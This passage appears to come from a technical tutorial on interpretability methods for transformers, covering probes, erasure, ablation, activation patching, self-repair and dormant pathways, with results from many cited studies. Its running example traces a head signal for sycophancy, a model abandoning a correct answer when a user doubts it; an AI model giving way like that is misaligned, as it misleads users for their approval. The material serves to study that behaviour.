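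Comparing the head with others whose contributions are of similar size shows whether its gain is unusual. Size matters because some layers write much longer vectors than others, so ranking heads by raw gain partly ranks them by length. A second comparison swaps the head's own contributions between dialogues about the same question. The swap keeps their lengths and directions and breaks only their link with the label, so any remaining gain comes from fitting the probe.

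The erasure test requires a little more work. Let m be the average of x in dialogues where the model gives way minus the average where it holds firm, and x̄ the average over all training dialogues. The erased stream is

x̃ = x − m (m · (x − x̄)) / (m · m)

If m isn't zero, both groups now have the same average, so no logistic regression can achieve a lower loss on these data than a constant guess. The loss is a convex function of the score, so replacing each example's score with its group's average can't raise the average loss. Because the two group averages are equal, this replacement gives every example the same score. On new dialogues, some information about the label remains because m is only an estimate, so the performance of a probe on x̃ is the baseline for judging what the head restores.

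The head must then run on x̃, because adding its contribution from the ordinary run would bring back the label even if the head had merely copied it from x. If the researcher erases the label only at the current token and the head restores it, the head must have brought it from another token or derived it from something nonlinear in x. To help distinguish these two cases, the researcher can also erase the label at the tokens the head attends to most. In the dinosaur dialogue, a head that copies the user's doubt from another token should restore the label after the first erasure but not after the second.

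### Heads that carry the same information

All four measurements become ambiguous when heads overlap. For example, two heads might write exactly the same thing in every dialogue, with a gap of 2 and noise of 1. The stream they write into carries no label information along that direction and has noise of only 0.3.

| Heads included | Gap | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
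| Either one | 2 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| Both | 4 | 2.02 | 0.92 |

Adding either head alone to the bare stream raises the result by 0.41, but adding both raises it by only 0.42. Subtracting either head from the full stream lowers the result by about 0.01, which would suggest that neither head matters. When adding a head produces a large gain but subtracting it produces only a small loss, it is therefore a sign that something else carries the same label.

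The other measurements don't identify which head is responsible either. If many heads carry the label, the head under study won't stand out from random comparison heads, even if it does contribute. This may well happen in practice, since the activations of one head in a trained model can often be predicted from those of another. In the erasure test, each of the two heads would restore the label on its own, which shows that either is enough to bring the label to this token, but not which one the model depends on.

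It helps to subtract heads in groups, starting with heads that share value vectors and then those whose scores rise and fall together across dialogues. In the example, subtracting both heads lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.50, so the pair did write the label. Averaging each head's effect over the two possible orders would assign 0.21 to each, but this is a convention for dividing credit.

None of these measurements shows whether later layers read the head's contribution. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this for whole layers of Llama 3.1 70B. They removed one layer's contribution from the input to a later layer, without letting the change spread further, and measured

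‖change in what the later layer adds‖ / ‖what it normally adds‖

A few pairs of layers stood out for their effects on later tokens, and the layers in some of these pairs were far apart. The same calculation for a single head could show which layers respond to its output, though a response may not affect the model's answer.

### Following a signal through later layers

A signal may fade because it is removed, diluted or re-encoded. To distinguish these causes, the natural direction to follow is v = W_O^h μ, the mean difference between the groups that the head writes to the residual stream. At each later point, the researcher records the gap between the groups along v, the standard deviation along v, and the score of a refitted probe.

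| What happened | Gap along v | Standard deviation along v | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later component removed the signal | Shrinks | Changes little | Fails, unless the label is elsewhere too |
| Later layers diluted it | Stays the same | Grows | May recover it by subtracting noise |
| Later layers re-encoded it | May shrink or stay | May change | Succeeds along another direction |

The stream is a sum, so the researcher can also trace a shrinking gap to particular components. Let m_c be the difference between component c's average outputs in the two groups. Its share is

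v · m_c / (v · v)

The shares of all the components that write between two points add up exactly to the change in the gap, expressed as a fraction of what the head wrote. A share of −0.9 means that a component cancelled 90% of the head's label signal. This could be a coincidence, so showing that the component removes the signal also requires evidence that it responds to the head.

### The clean-up study

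The clearest example of removal comes from GELU-4L, a small model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a stream 512 numbers wide. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied it in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* to test a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that some components free up space in the stream by clearing what earlier ones wrote. The paper defines this clean-up in three steps: a component writes to the stream, later components read what it wrote, and another component then reads it and writes its negative.

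To follow a head's output b through the stream a, Janiak and colleagues used the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means b is fully present along its own direction, and 0 means nothing is left along it. They measured this ratio for every component on 300 random samples of the training data. L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, the first layer) stood out. Its ratio was close to 0 before it wrote and about 1 afterwards. The ratio stayed near 1 through the rest of that layer and all of the next, then fell to 0.12 after the attention step in layer 2.

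Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2. The median of their summed projection ratios was −0.907, so together they typically removed about nine tenths of its output. The middle half of the values ran from −1.128 to −0.700, so the heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

Janiak and colleagues then tested whether the six heads were responding to L0H2. They subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the layer-2 heads use to compute their value vectors, but left it in the residual stream and kept the attention weights the same. This raised the projection ratio after the layer-2 attention step from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimated that about 85% of the removal in that layer depended on the heads reading L0H2's output. The ratio still fell somewhat in later layers, so other components probably also remove some of that output.

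Because of the removal, direct logit attribution, a common method for judging what a head does, also gave misleading results for L0H2. The method multiplies a head's output by the matrix that turns the final stream into logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, and ignores everything that later layers do. Janiak and colleagues used it on 30 text samples to measure how L0H2, and the part of the six heads' output that depended on L0H2, each affected the logit gap between the model's two most likely next tokens. The two sets of effects had a correlation of −0.702, and on average the six heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent effect.

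They also built prompts on which direct logit attribution gives a plainly wrong answer. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model gives "bottom" a higher probability than "top", and the method attributes part of this difference to L0H2. But replacing L0H2's input with any of 300 unrelated texts left its apparent effect about the same, so the head could not have been using the sentence to determine the next word. The same replacement greatly changed the apparent effects of four other heads.

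The study is good evidence that one set of heads removes another head's output, though only for one head in one small model. It is weaker evidence that a useful signal can disappear after use, because none of the experiments measures what the layers in between did with L0H2's output, which is the middle step of the definition.

The projection ratio also depends on the whole output, including any part that is the same in every text. Suppose a head always writes a vector of length 10 along one direction and adds a label signal of ±1 along a perpendicular direction. Removing the constant part lowers the projection ratio from 1 to 1/101, or about 0.01, but leaves the label signal unchanged. L0H2's nearly constant effect across unrelated texts suggests that this matters here. For a head that carries a label, the share along v is the better measure, because subtracting one group's average from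 the other's cancels the constant part.

### Evidence of clean-up in other models

Other studies have found cancellation in other models, though it was usually less complete. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced single heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text and examined neurons in the last MLP. In Pythia 160M, they studied the 2% of tokens on which this MLP compensated most for the replacement of one head. On most of these tokens, the neuron that changed most had been lowering the correct next token's score, and it did so less after the replacement. They also found such neurons in Pythia 410M, GPT-2 Small and Llama 7B.

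Rushing and Nanda use the term "erasure" only when the later component depends causally on the earlier one, since something further upstream could drive both. In their illustration, a head adds x to a logit and a later component that reads the head's output adds −0.7x, leaving 0.3x. The neurons involved varied between prompts, and none was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the selected tokens. This finding is narrower than the one in GELU-4L because it covers only the head's effect on next-token scores, and only for tokens chosen for a strong effect.

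Attention heads can also cancel predictions made by earlier components. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small whose main role is to lower the score of a word that earlier components predict and that already appears in the text. Some of the findings carry over to larger models, but there is no equally detailed account of the mechanism in those models.

The evidence for a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, is only indirect. Csordás and colleagues used ten mathematics problems to compute the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and what the stream already contains. Some early layers mostly reinforced the stream, but the similarity was largely negative for the rest of the first half of the model, which they interpret as erasing existing content. The similarity became positive around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already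 there. They note that the measure misses new information written at the same time, and that overlapping features make the values harder to interpret. A negative average also doesn't identify which component's output a layer is cancelling.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can delete values from the residual stream by constructing weights that write numbers to it, read them and then delete them. The proof doesn't show how often training produces such weights.

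### Deleting an output once the next block has read it

A model can also stop needing a signal that is still in the stream. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to sort lists of numbers. The final stream in such a model is the sum of five vectors:

e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

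Here e is the token embedding, a₁ and a₂ are the two attention outputs, and m₁ and m₂ are the two MLP outputs. Removing the first attention step entirely reduced the share of correctly sorted lists to zero in all of the study's sorting models, so the models needed a₁.

Gatmiry and colleagues then let the first MLP read a₁ as usual and deleted a₁ from the stream right after. They did this in 17 models that rely on both attention layers, using 500 random lists for each. The models made the same prediction as before at 99.9% of output positions on average, and at least 98.5% in every model. The first MLP had evidently put everything the later steps needed from a₁ into its own output.

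In these models, a probe that followed a₁ beyond the first layer would therefore track a signal that no longer matters. Unless another component cancels it, a₁ stays in the residual stream and can pass a persistence test up to the last layer. If the model did cancel it, the test would fail, but the model would sort almost equally well. Persistence after the first MLP is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model used a₁.

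Deleting m₁ just before the final prediction, after the second layer had read it, gave less uniform results. In 12 of the 17 models, at least 91% of predictions stayed the same (97.6% on average). In the other five, only 2–47% did. So how long a model depends on a signal can differ between training runs of the same architecture, although the five models in which most predictions changed were concentrated in the settings with the largest sets of possible numbers.

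These are tiny models trained on one artificial task, so we should not expect such a clean pipeline in Llama 3 8B. But we can try the same deletion on one of its heads. If removing W_O^h z_h before the MLP changes the model's answers and removing it just after the MLP does not, the MLP's output is the place to look for the signal.

### Dilution as the stream grows

Later layers can make a signal hard to detect even if they write nothing that cancels it. The blog post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports measurements of the stream's length in several models. In GPT-2 XL, it grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. A contribution of constant length therefore halves relative to the stream in about 16 layers, and shrinks to about a fifth of its original relative size over all 36.

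The post suggests that models dilute old content because deleting it is difficult. Each block receives a normalised copy of the stream, which lacks the original scale, so the block can't easily write the exact negative of earlier content. Writing new content at a slightly larger scale is easier. Some Pythia models are an exception, since the norm of their stream shrinks in places.

*SiameseNorm* (2026) describes near-exponential growth of the residual stream in models that normalise only the input to each block, and regards dilution as a cost of this design. Later layers have to produce ever larger outputs to have any influence, and Csordás and colleagues found that those in Llama 3.1 70B often don't. Each layer's contribution relative to the stream was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few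 layers. A head in the second half may therefore show a small gain simply because of its position, so the fairest comparison is with heads in the same layer.

As the stream grows, a probe's score depends on how much new variation falls along v, not on length itself. If every dialogue's stream became five times as long without changing direction, the ranking would stay the same. Suppose instead that the gap along v stays at 2 while the noise grows from 1 to 4.9, matching the stream's growth in GPT-2 XL. The AUROC along v then falls from 0.92 to 0.61. If the new content lies in other directions, the AUROC stays at 0.92, but normalisation still shrinks the signal that later heads receive.

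A small share of the stream can still affect the model's performance. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced what makes a head attend to one token rather than another. They split the output of each earlier component along the directions that the head's queries and keys respond to, and kept as signals the pieces whose removal made the attention collapse. Most signals needed only one direction. The main task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Removing groups of signals left the stream almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to the original, but often measurably changed how well the model did the task.

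*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that layer 30 of an ordinary model can't select the output of layer 3, so the information has to survive every addition in between. Models with attention residuals avoid this problem because each layer receives a mixture of stored earlier outputs. A head's signal can be missing from one layer's mixture and still be available to the next layer, so the persistence test has to include the stored outputs as well.

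### Re-encoding

Sometimes a label becomes unreadable because the model has turned it into something else. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token and its neighbours. They trained the probes on a random sample of 428,000 tokens, then tested them on prompts about well-known people, places and works that the models completed correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama 2 7B.

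At most tokens, the early layers kept this information, but at the last token of a name, the probes quickly became unable to identify either the earlier tokens or the current one. The same happened at the end of ordinary words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "northeastern", which is four tokens in Llama 2 7B. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the early layers combine the tokens into a single unit of meaning, much like a dictionary entry.

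The models still answered questions about these names, so they must have retained information about who or what the text was about. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues also implies that the vector at the last token should, in principle, still determine the exact tokens. The information about the tokens most likely changed form. The probes were trained on all kinds of tokens, so they detect the format that most tokens share. A probe trained only on the last tokens of names might recover more.

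A sycophancy signal could change in a similar way. A head might bring the user's doubt to the current token, and an MLP might combine it with the model's confidence in its first answer. The doubt would then be hard to find along v, but a refitted probe could predict the outcome better than before. To connect the new signal to the head, a researcher has to change the head's contribution, rerun the later layers, and check whether the new signal changes.

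## Testing whether the model uses the signal

A signal in the residual stream affects the model's answer only if a later component responds to it and that response reaches the output. Suppose two coordinates of the stream, a and b, both equal 1 when the model will give way and −1 when it will hold firm, but every later weight matrix multiplies a by zero. A probe can decode the label from a all the way to the last layer, yet changing a never changes the answer. Probing can't distinguish a from b because they always have the same value, so the researcher has to change one while leaving the other alone and check whether the answer changes.

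Such an intervention replaces an activation while the model is running, lets the later layers continue from the new value, and measures the output. In the dinosaur dialogue, one measure is how often the model abandons its first answer. A finer measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the token that begins an apology minus the logit of the token that begins a defence of the first answer. Both are worth reporting, because the logit difference picks up partial effects and the share of changed answers shows whether they are large enough to matter.

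### Four interventions and their controls

Damaging almost any part of a network has some effect, so every intervention needs a random control of similar size. The coarsest intervention is ablation, which replaces a head's whole output with a value that doesn't depend on the current dialogue.

| Ablation | Replacement for z_h | What the head loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything it writes, including any part that is the same in every dialogue |
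| Mean | Its average over many dialogues | Only what varies between dialogues |
| Resample | Its value on another dialogue, drawn at random | The link to this dialogue, though it now carries information about the other one |

A change of coordinates inside the head multiplies the output and its replacement by the same matrix, so it doesn't alter the effect of any of these ablations. Mean ablation is usually the best starting point for studying what distinguishes two groups of dialogues. The control is to ablate other heads in the same layer whose contributions vary by a similar amount. For a set of heads, the control is to ablate random sets of the same size.

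Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran such a control on a small transformer that identifies which sprays of particles in a collider come from top quarks. Six of its 16 heads were enough to reach 97.3% of the full model's AUROC, but this set ranked only at the 96th percentile of random six-head sets, so roughly 320 of the 8,008 possible sets would do at least as well. The 97.3% also overstates how much of the model's performance the six heads recover, because random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is already at least half of the full model's.

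A more specific intervention blocks one attention connection. The researcher sets the score between the current token and one earlier token to minus infinity before the softmax, so the connection's weight becomes zero and the other weights grow to sum to 1. In the dinosaur dialogue, this could stop one head from attending to the user's doubt while leaving its other connections in place. The control blocks a random connection from the same token, preferably one with a similar attention weight.

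The third intervention removes one direction u from the stream, as in the erasure test, so that every dialogue has the same value along u. To test the signal that a head writes, u should be W_O^h μ, not the probe's weights. The removal also deletes whatever other components wrote along u, so it tests whether the model uses the signal rather than whether it uses this head. If later layers write the signal again, the researcher has to repeat the removal after each of them. Aamir and Bin Adil intervene in this way on their sycophancy direction. The control is to remove random directions along which the dialogues vary about as much as they do along u. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, a direction chosen purely at random contains on average only 1/4,096 of the total variance, so removing it may have no effect for that reason alone.

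The most specific test is activation patching, which copies an activation from a matched prompt that differs in one respect. Unlike an ablation, it can show what an activation carries as well as whether the model needs it. Researchers often report a recovery score, where LD is the logit difference:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 0 means that copying the activation from the clean run into the corrupted one changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. The score only makes sense if the two inputs reliably produce different outputs. Rai and Ganguly corrupted top-quark jets by swapping in particles from a sample that was itself half top quarks. The model rated the corrupted jets slightly more top-like than the originals, so the score's denominator (the clean output minus the corrupted output) was negative and the usual reading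 no longer applied.

One control for patching is to use a donor prompt with the same outcome as the receiving prompt, which should barely change the output. Another is to patch a random head at the same token. Patching in both directions also helps. Suppose two heads each carry information about the user's doubt, and either is enough to make the model give way. Patching one head from a dialogue without doubt into one with doubt then changes nothing, because the other head still carries the information. Patching the same head from the dialogue with doubt into the one without makes the model give way. If the model needs both heads, the first patch stops it from giving way and the second changes nothing. Adding a chosen vector, rather than a value from a real run, is called steering and needs further checks.

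### Bracket sequences

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* applies all but the first of these interventions to models that must close nested brackets with the right type. The models have two layers, numbered 0 and 1, with one head each, and a stream of up to 64 numbers. The four hardest versions of the task use 20 to 40 bracket types, nested up to 18 deep. The outcome is accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart, and it is above 99.8% in all four versions.

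A probe could decode nesting depth (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth in the base model) and, less well, the distance between brackets in the nesting tree (0.35). Removing the depth directions from the stream left accuracy on the harder versions unchanged. The table shows how much removing the distance directions reduced accuracy in the base model.

| Directions removed | Distance directions | Random directions |
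|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing random directions did more damage than removing distance directions every time, probably because random directions overlap a little with everything the model needs. Removing 16 or more of the 64 directions did a lot of damage even when they were distance directions, but at that point the damage is no longer much evidence about distance in particular.

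Attention in layer 1 gave very different results. At each closing bracket, the head puts about 98% of its weight on the last bracket still open. Masking that one connection lowered accuracy by an average of 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random connection. Accuracy fell to between 2% and 5% in the four versions, almost exactly chance for 20 to 40 types. The random connection is a weak comparison, though, because most connections have hardly any weight. Masking a connection with 98% of the weight also makes the remaining weights about 50 times larger, so the head's output becomes unusual as well as uninformative.

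Patching avoids that problem. The researchers changed the type of one opening bracket, kept the cases where the model then closed it wrongly, and copied activations from the original run into the altered one. At the closing position, recovery was 0 at every point before layer-1 attention and 1 from there on. The paper acknowledges that the 1 follows from the architecture. No later step reads from another token, so once the stream at this position matches the original, the output must match too. The 0 just before layer-1 attention is more informative. It means the closing position did not yet contain a usable bracket type, so layer-1 attention must have brought it there.

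The finding that the model does not use depth and distance needs qualifying. The same study also removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys of layer 1 instead of from the stream. Removing 8, 16 or 32 dimensions lowered the attention weight on the correct bracket by 0.778, 0.816 and 0.890, respectively. The researchers conclude that the decoded directions help to compute where the head attends. They had fitted their probes to the stream after the last layer, and if they also removed the directions there, the removal came too late to affect attention. However, they compare the query and key result with removal from the stream, not with removing random directions from queries and keys. Removing random directions from the stream did considerable damage, so removing them from queries and keys might too.

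Second, removing a direction can miss a signal that the model uses. Removing the directions of the probe that perfectly identified the last open bracket had a much smaller effect than masking the connection. The model's output depends only on the final stream, so that stream must contain the bracket type, and the removal evidently left it in a form that the model could still use. The same could have happened with depth and distance. Accuracy on bracket types may also be the wrong outcome to measure for depth, because depth mainly matters for predicting when the maximum has been reached and a bracket has to close.

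The single-connection result partly held for templated sentences in which the model had to match a verb to its subject. Masking the connection from verb to subject in layer 1 lowered accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the model also used layer 0, and accuracy fell to chance only when the connection was masked in both layers. One of the bracket models relied on layer 0 instead of layer 1, so a mask at a fixed layer can miss the mechanism in another training run.

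### Base-digit extraction

Arithmetic allows a sharper test, because the steps that a model might compute are known in advance. In Darade and Thorat (2026), *Represented Is Not Computed*, small transformers receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and have to give that digit of N in base B:

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. For N = 255 and B = 16, the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. Three ten-layer models, trained from different starting weights, answered 99.83% of new problems correctly on average.

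The formula suggests computing B^D, dividing N by it, rounding down and taking the remainder. Linear probes could decode these quantities from the model. At the token for D, a probe recovered N / B^D with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.50 for a regression on N, B and D themselves. But probes could also decode the intermediate quantities to a substantial degree from untrained copies of the model, in some cases nearly as well as after training. For N / B^D, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one.

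Darade and Thorat then blocked attention from the output tokens to the D token. Blocking it in all ten layers lowered accuracy to 32.06%. Blocking it only in layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91.04%, but also blocking it in layer 1 lowered accuracy to 35.06%. The output tokens therefore depend most on what the D token holds very early, whereas N / B^D is easiest to decode from the D token at layer 2. This suggests that the output tokens use something simpler than the quotient.

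To find out what the output tokens read from the D token, the researchers patched only the keys and values those tokens read from it and left the D token's own stream unchanged. Each test problem had three donors, one differing from it only in N, one only in B and one only in D.

| Donor differs in | Model keeps the original answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
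| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output tokens read only D from the D token, even though that token also contains quantities that depend on N and B. If they had read N / B^D, a donor with a different N should have changed the answer. The N and B donors also serve as controls, since any effect of patching itself would have appeared with them too.

The experiment rules out one route for the quotient but does not rule out the calculation itself. A search for a smaller set of connections kept about a fifth of them, and the model still reached 93.4% accuracy. In that set, information about N, B and D mostly travelled separately to the output tokens. The model may do the division at those tokens, but Darade and Thorat did not examine how that last stage works.

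### When other components compensate

In Rushing and Nanda's illustration, a later component cancels 70% of what a head adds to a logit. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 30% of the head's direct contribution. This compensation, called self-repair, can make a head look unimportant, but the smaller effect correctly measures how much the model's output depends on the head.

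Compensation might come from components that switch on when something breaks, or from opposition that was already present, as in that illustration. A single ablation can't distinguish the two, so Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied how much of a signal they removed. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the answer.

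They set these core neurons to a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value on the paired statement and 0 is halfway between. Then they measured how much each later direction r contributed to the correct answer. Between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A negative slope γ_r means that the direction opposes the core signal in the normal model and opposes it less as the signal shrinks. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues also fitted lines at three doses and used them to predict the results at doses they had left out, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The pattern held for seven of the ten heads they could test in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, and all seven had negative slopes.

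This is good evidence that much apparent repair is ordinary opposition ending. It doesn't show how common such opposition is, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose output favours or suppresses words for truth and falsehood, and studied mainly one task. They also tested Rushing and Nanda's explanation for part of self-repair, which is that removing a component can shorten the final stream, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. This accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked.

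Heads that compensate for a removed head may not respond to it directly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads that retrieve earlier information in Pythia 410M, one by one. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied words gradually stopped doing so. When the researchers cut only the direct paths from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the suppression still weakened, but the backup heads did not contribute more. The removal evidently triggers the backup heads through some other path.

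Self-repair is likely when removing a head has less effect than its direct contribution to the logits suggests and later components' contributions change at the same time. Repeating the ablation with the later components held at their original values isolates the head's direct effect. Varying the strength of the ablation while those components are free to change then shows whether they respond in proportion.

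If overlapping heads may be hiding one another's effects, the researcher should remove them together. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracks two heads in layer 3 of Pythia 14M that help with ambiguous words. Early in training, removing both did far more damage than removing either alone, but by the end, removing one of them had almost the same effect as removing both. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 50 sets of two or more heads whose joint removal was meant to produce a particular impairment. None of the heads produced it alone, but the search had discarded heads it could do without, which weakens this evidence. The paper also warns that patching heads one by one can't show which head feeds which. Showing this requires path patching, which replaces the signal on a single connection between two components.

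### Zero, mean and unusual states

Zero and mean ablation can rank heads in opposite orders. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference in every dialogue, plus or minus 0.1 depending on the label, and a second head adds 1 or −1 depending on the label. Zero ablation changes the result by about 3 for the first head and 1 for the second. Mean ablation changes it by 0.1 and 1. The second head matters more for explaining why the model gives way in some dialogues and not others, but the first may still write information the model relies on in every dialogue.

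Zero ablation can also push a neuron far past the false partner's value, or strengthen the signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, which is four times as far from the midpoint as the false partner's value and on the same side. On the false statement the dose is +4, which strengthens the signal. Setting the neuron to its mean of 4 gives a dose of 0 on both. But the dose from mean ablation still varies from pair to pair, because some pairs differ much less than others.

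If zero ablation and mean ablation give different results, the researcher can compare zero and the head's mean with the head's normal outputs, then run resample ablation as a third test. An effect that appears only with zero ablation probably comes from removing the constant part of the head's output or from pushing the model into a state it never normally reaches. Resampling keeps each head's output realistic, but the combination of that output with the rest of the dialogue may still be unusual.

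Unusual states matter because they can activate what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls hidden pathways: parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but influence behaviour during an intervention. The model then gives the expected answer for a reason that plays no part in its normal operation. One proposed safeguard is to measure how far a changed activation lies from ordinary ones. The software library that *reward-lens* (2026) describes flags a patched activation a when its Mahalanobis distance from the mean μ exceeds 2:

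D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where Σ is the covariance matrix. Taken literally, this threshold is far too low for head outputs. The average of D² over ordinary activations equals their number of dimensions, so a typical output of 128 numbers already has a distance of about 11. The library then labels a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference, which would also condemn patches that work for the right reason.

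Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested distance-based safeguards by building hidden pathways into four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 7B. The added units were inactive on all the test prompts, so they could tell exactly which interventions depended on those units. They considered only interventions that produced the expected answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for detecting interventions that worked through an added pathway. Those interventions tended to lie closer to ordinary activations than the genuine ones did. Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent results.

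A check further along in the model worked better. Liu and Chen forced later neurons to stay within the range they normally have when the model gives the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

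In models without added pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed the check. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5 7B that excluded the most obvious directions and optimised for any other direction that changed the answer. On subject-verb agreement, about 30% of that search's successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. The low rate for standard interventions is reassuring, but the check would have caught at most 2.6% of the cases in which only the combination was abnormal.

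### The dispute over patching one direction

Patching a single direction v (of length 1) replaces an activation h with h + (v · h' − v · h) v, where h' comes from the donor. Even if this changes the answer as expected, that is not enough to conclude that v carries the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x.

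The first hidden number, h₁, varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second, h₂, would affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a donor run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden vector becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. The patch doesn't change h₃, the only number that normally carries the input to the output. It instead uses the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero, which activates a normally dormant path.

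Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentences about Mary and John as Franco and colleagues. The relevant information was whether the repeated name, John, comes first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patching best changes the answer. They applied it to the neurons of an MLP that earlier work had found to matter little for this task, and to the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

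| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The output matrix maps much of the MLP direction to zero, so that part could not affect the answer by itself. Yet removing it eliminated most of the patch's effect, as the dormant-path explanation predicts. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect in the corresponding check, so Makelov and colleagues regard it as genuine.

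Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check also rejects the correct direction in the tiny network. Removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation, patching along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But they did not rescale the shortened vector to length 1. They expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but with it the patch gives 5. The patch also gives 5 for the spurious direction, because this network's output matrix responds to only one direction. So the check accepts both directions here. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions in this example, so it illustrates the problem but does not settle how to diagnose it.

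The objections about GPT-2 are stronger. The intervention changed 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything, since DAS often changes far more when a model does use a variable. They also note that a large relative change in logits can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction may have meant nothing beyond that pair. Makelov and colleagues defend the logit measure in their own paper by arguing that several components often share a signal, and that three components with an effect of about 50% each would together change the answer.

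The comparison with the whole MLP seems the best evidence for a dormant path, and it doesn't depend on how the direction is divided up. Replacing every neuron in the layer with its value from the donor slightly helped the model give its original answer. If the layer normally carried the name's position in the patched direction, the full patch should have some of the same effect, unless other directions in the layer cancel it. Liu and Chen also found that optimised searches readily use dormant paths where they exist. When the added pathways worked by pushing neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS successes on the pronoun task went mainly through them. How often unmodified models contain such paths remains uncertain.

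The check is slightly different for attention heads. A single head's output projection normally maps no direction to zero, so there is nothing to remove. Across a whole layer, the joined head outputs can include directions that the projection maps to zero. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, these joined outputs contain 512 more numbers than the residual stream, so at least 512 directions have no effect. For one head, it is more useful to compare patching the direction with patching the entire head output. If only patching the direction works, a dormant path is a serious possibility. Repeating the patch with the plain mean difference between the two groups helps to rule this out, because finding that difference involves no search for an effect on the answer.

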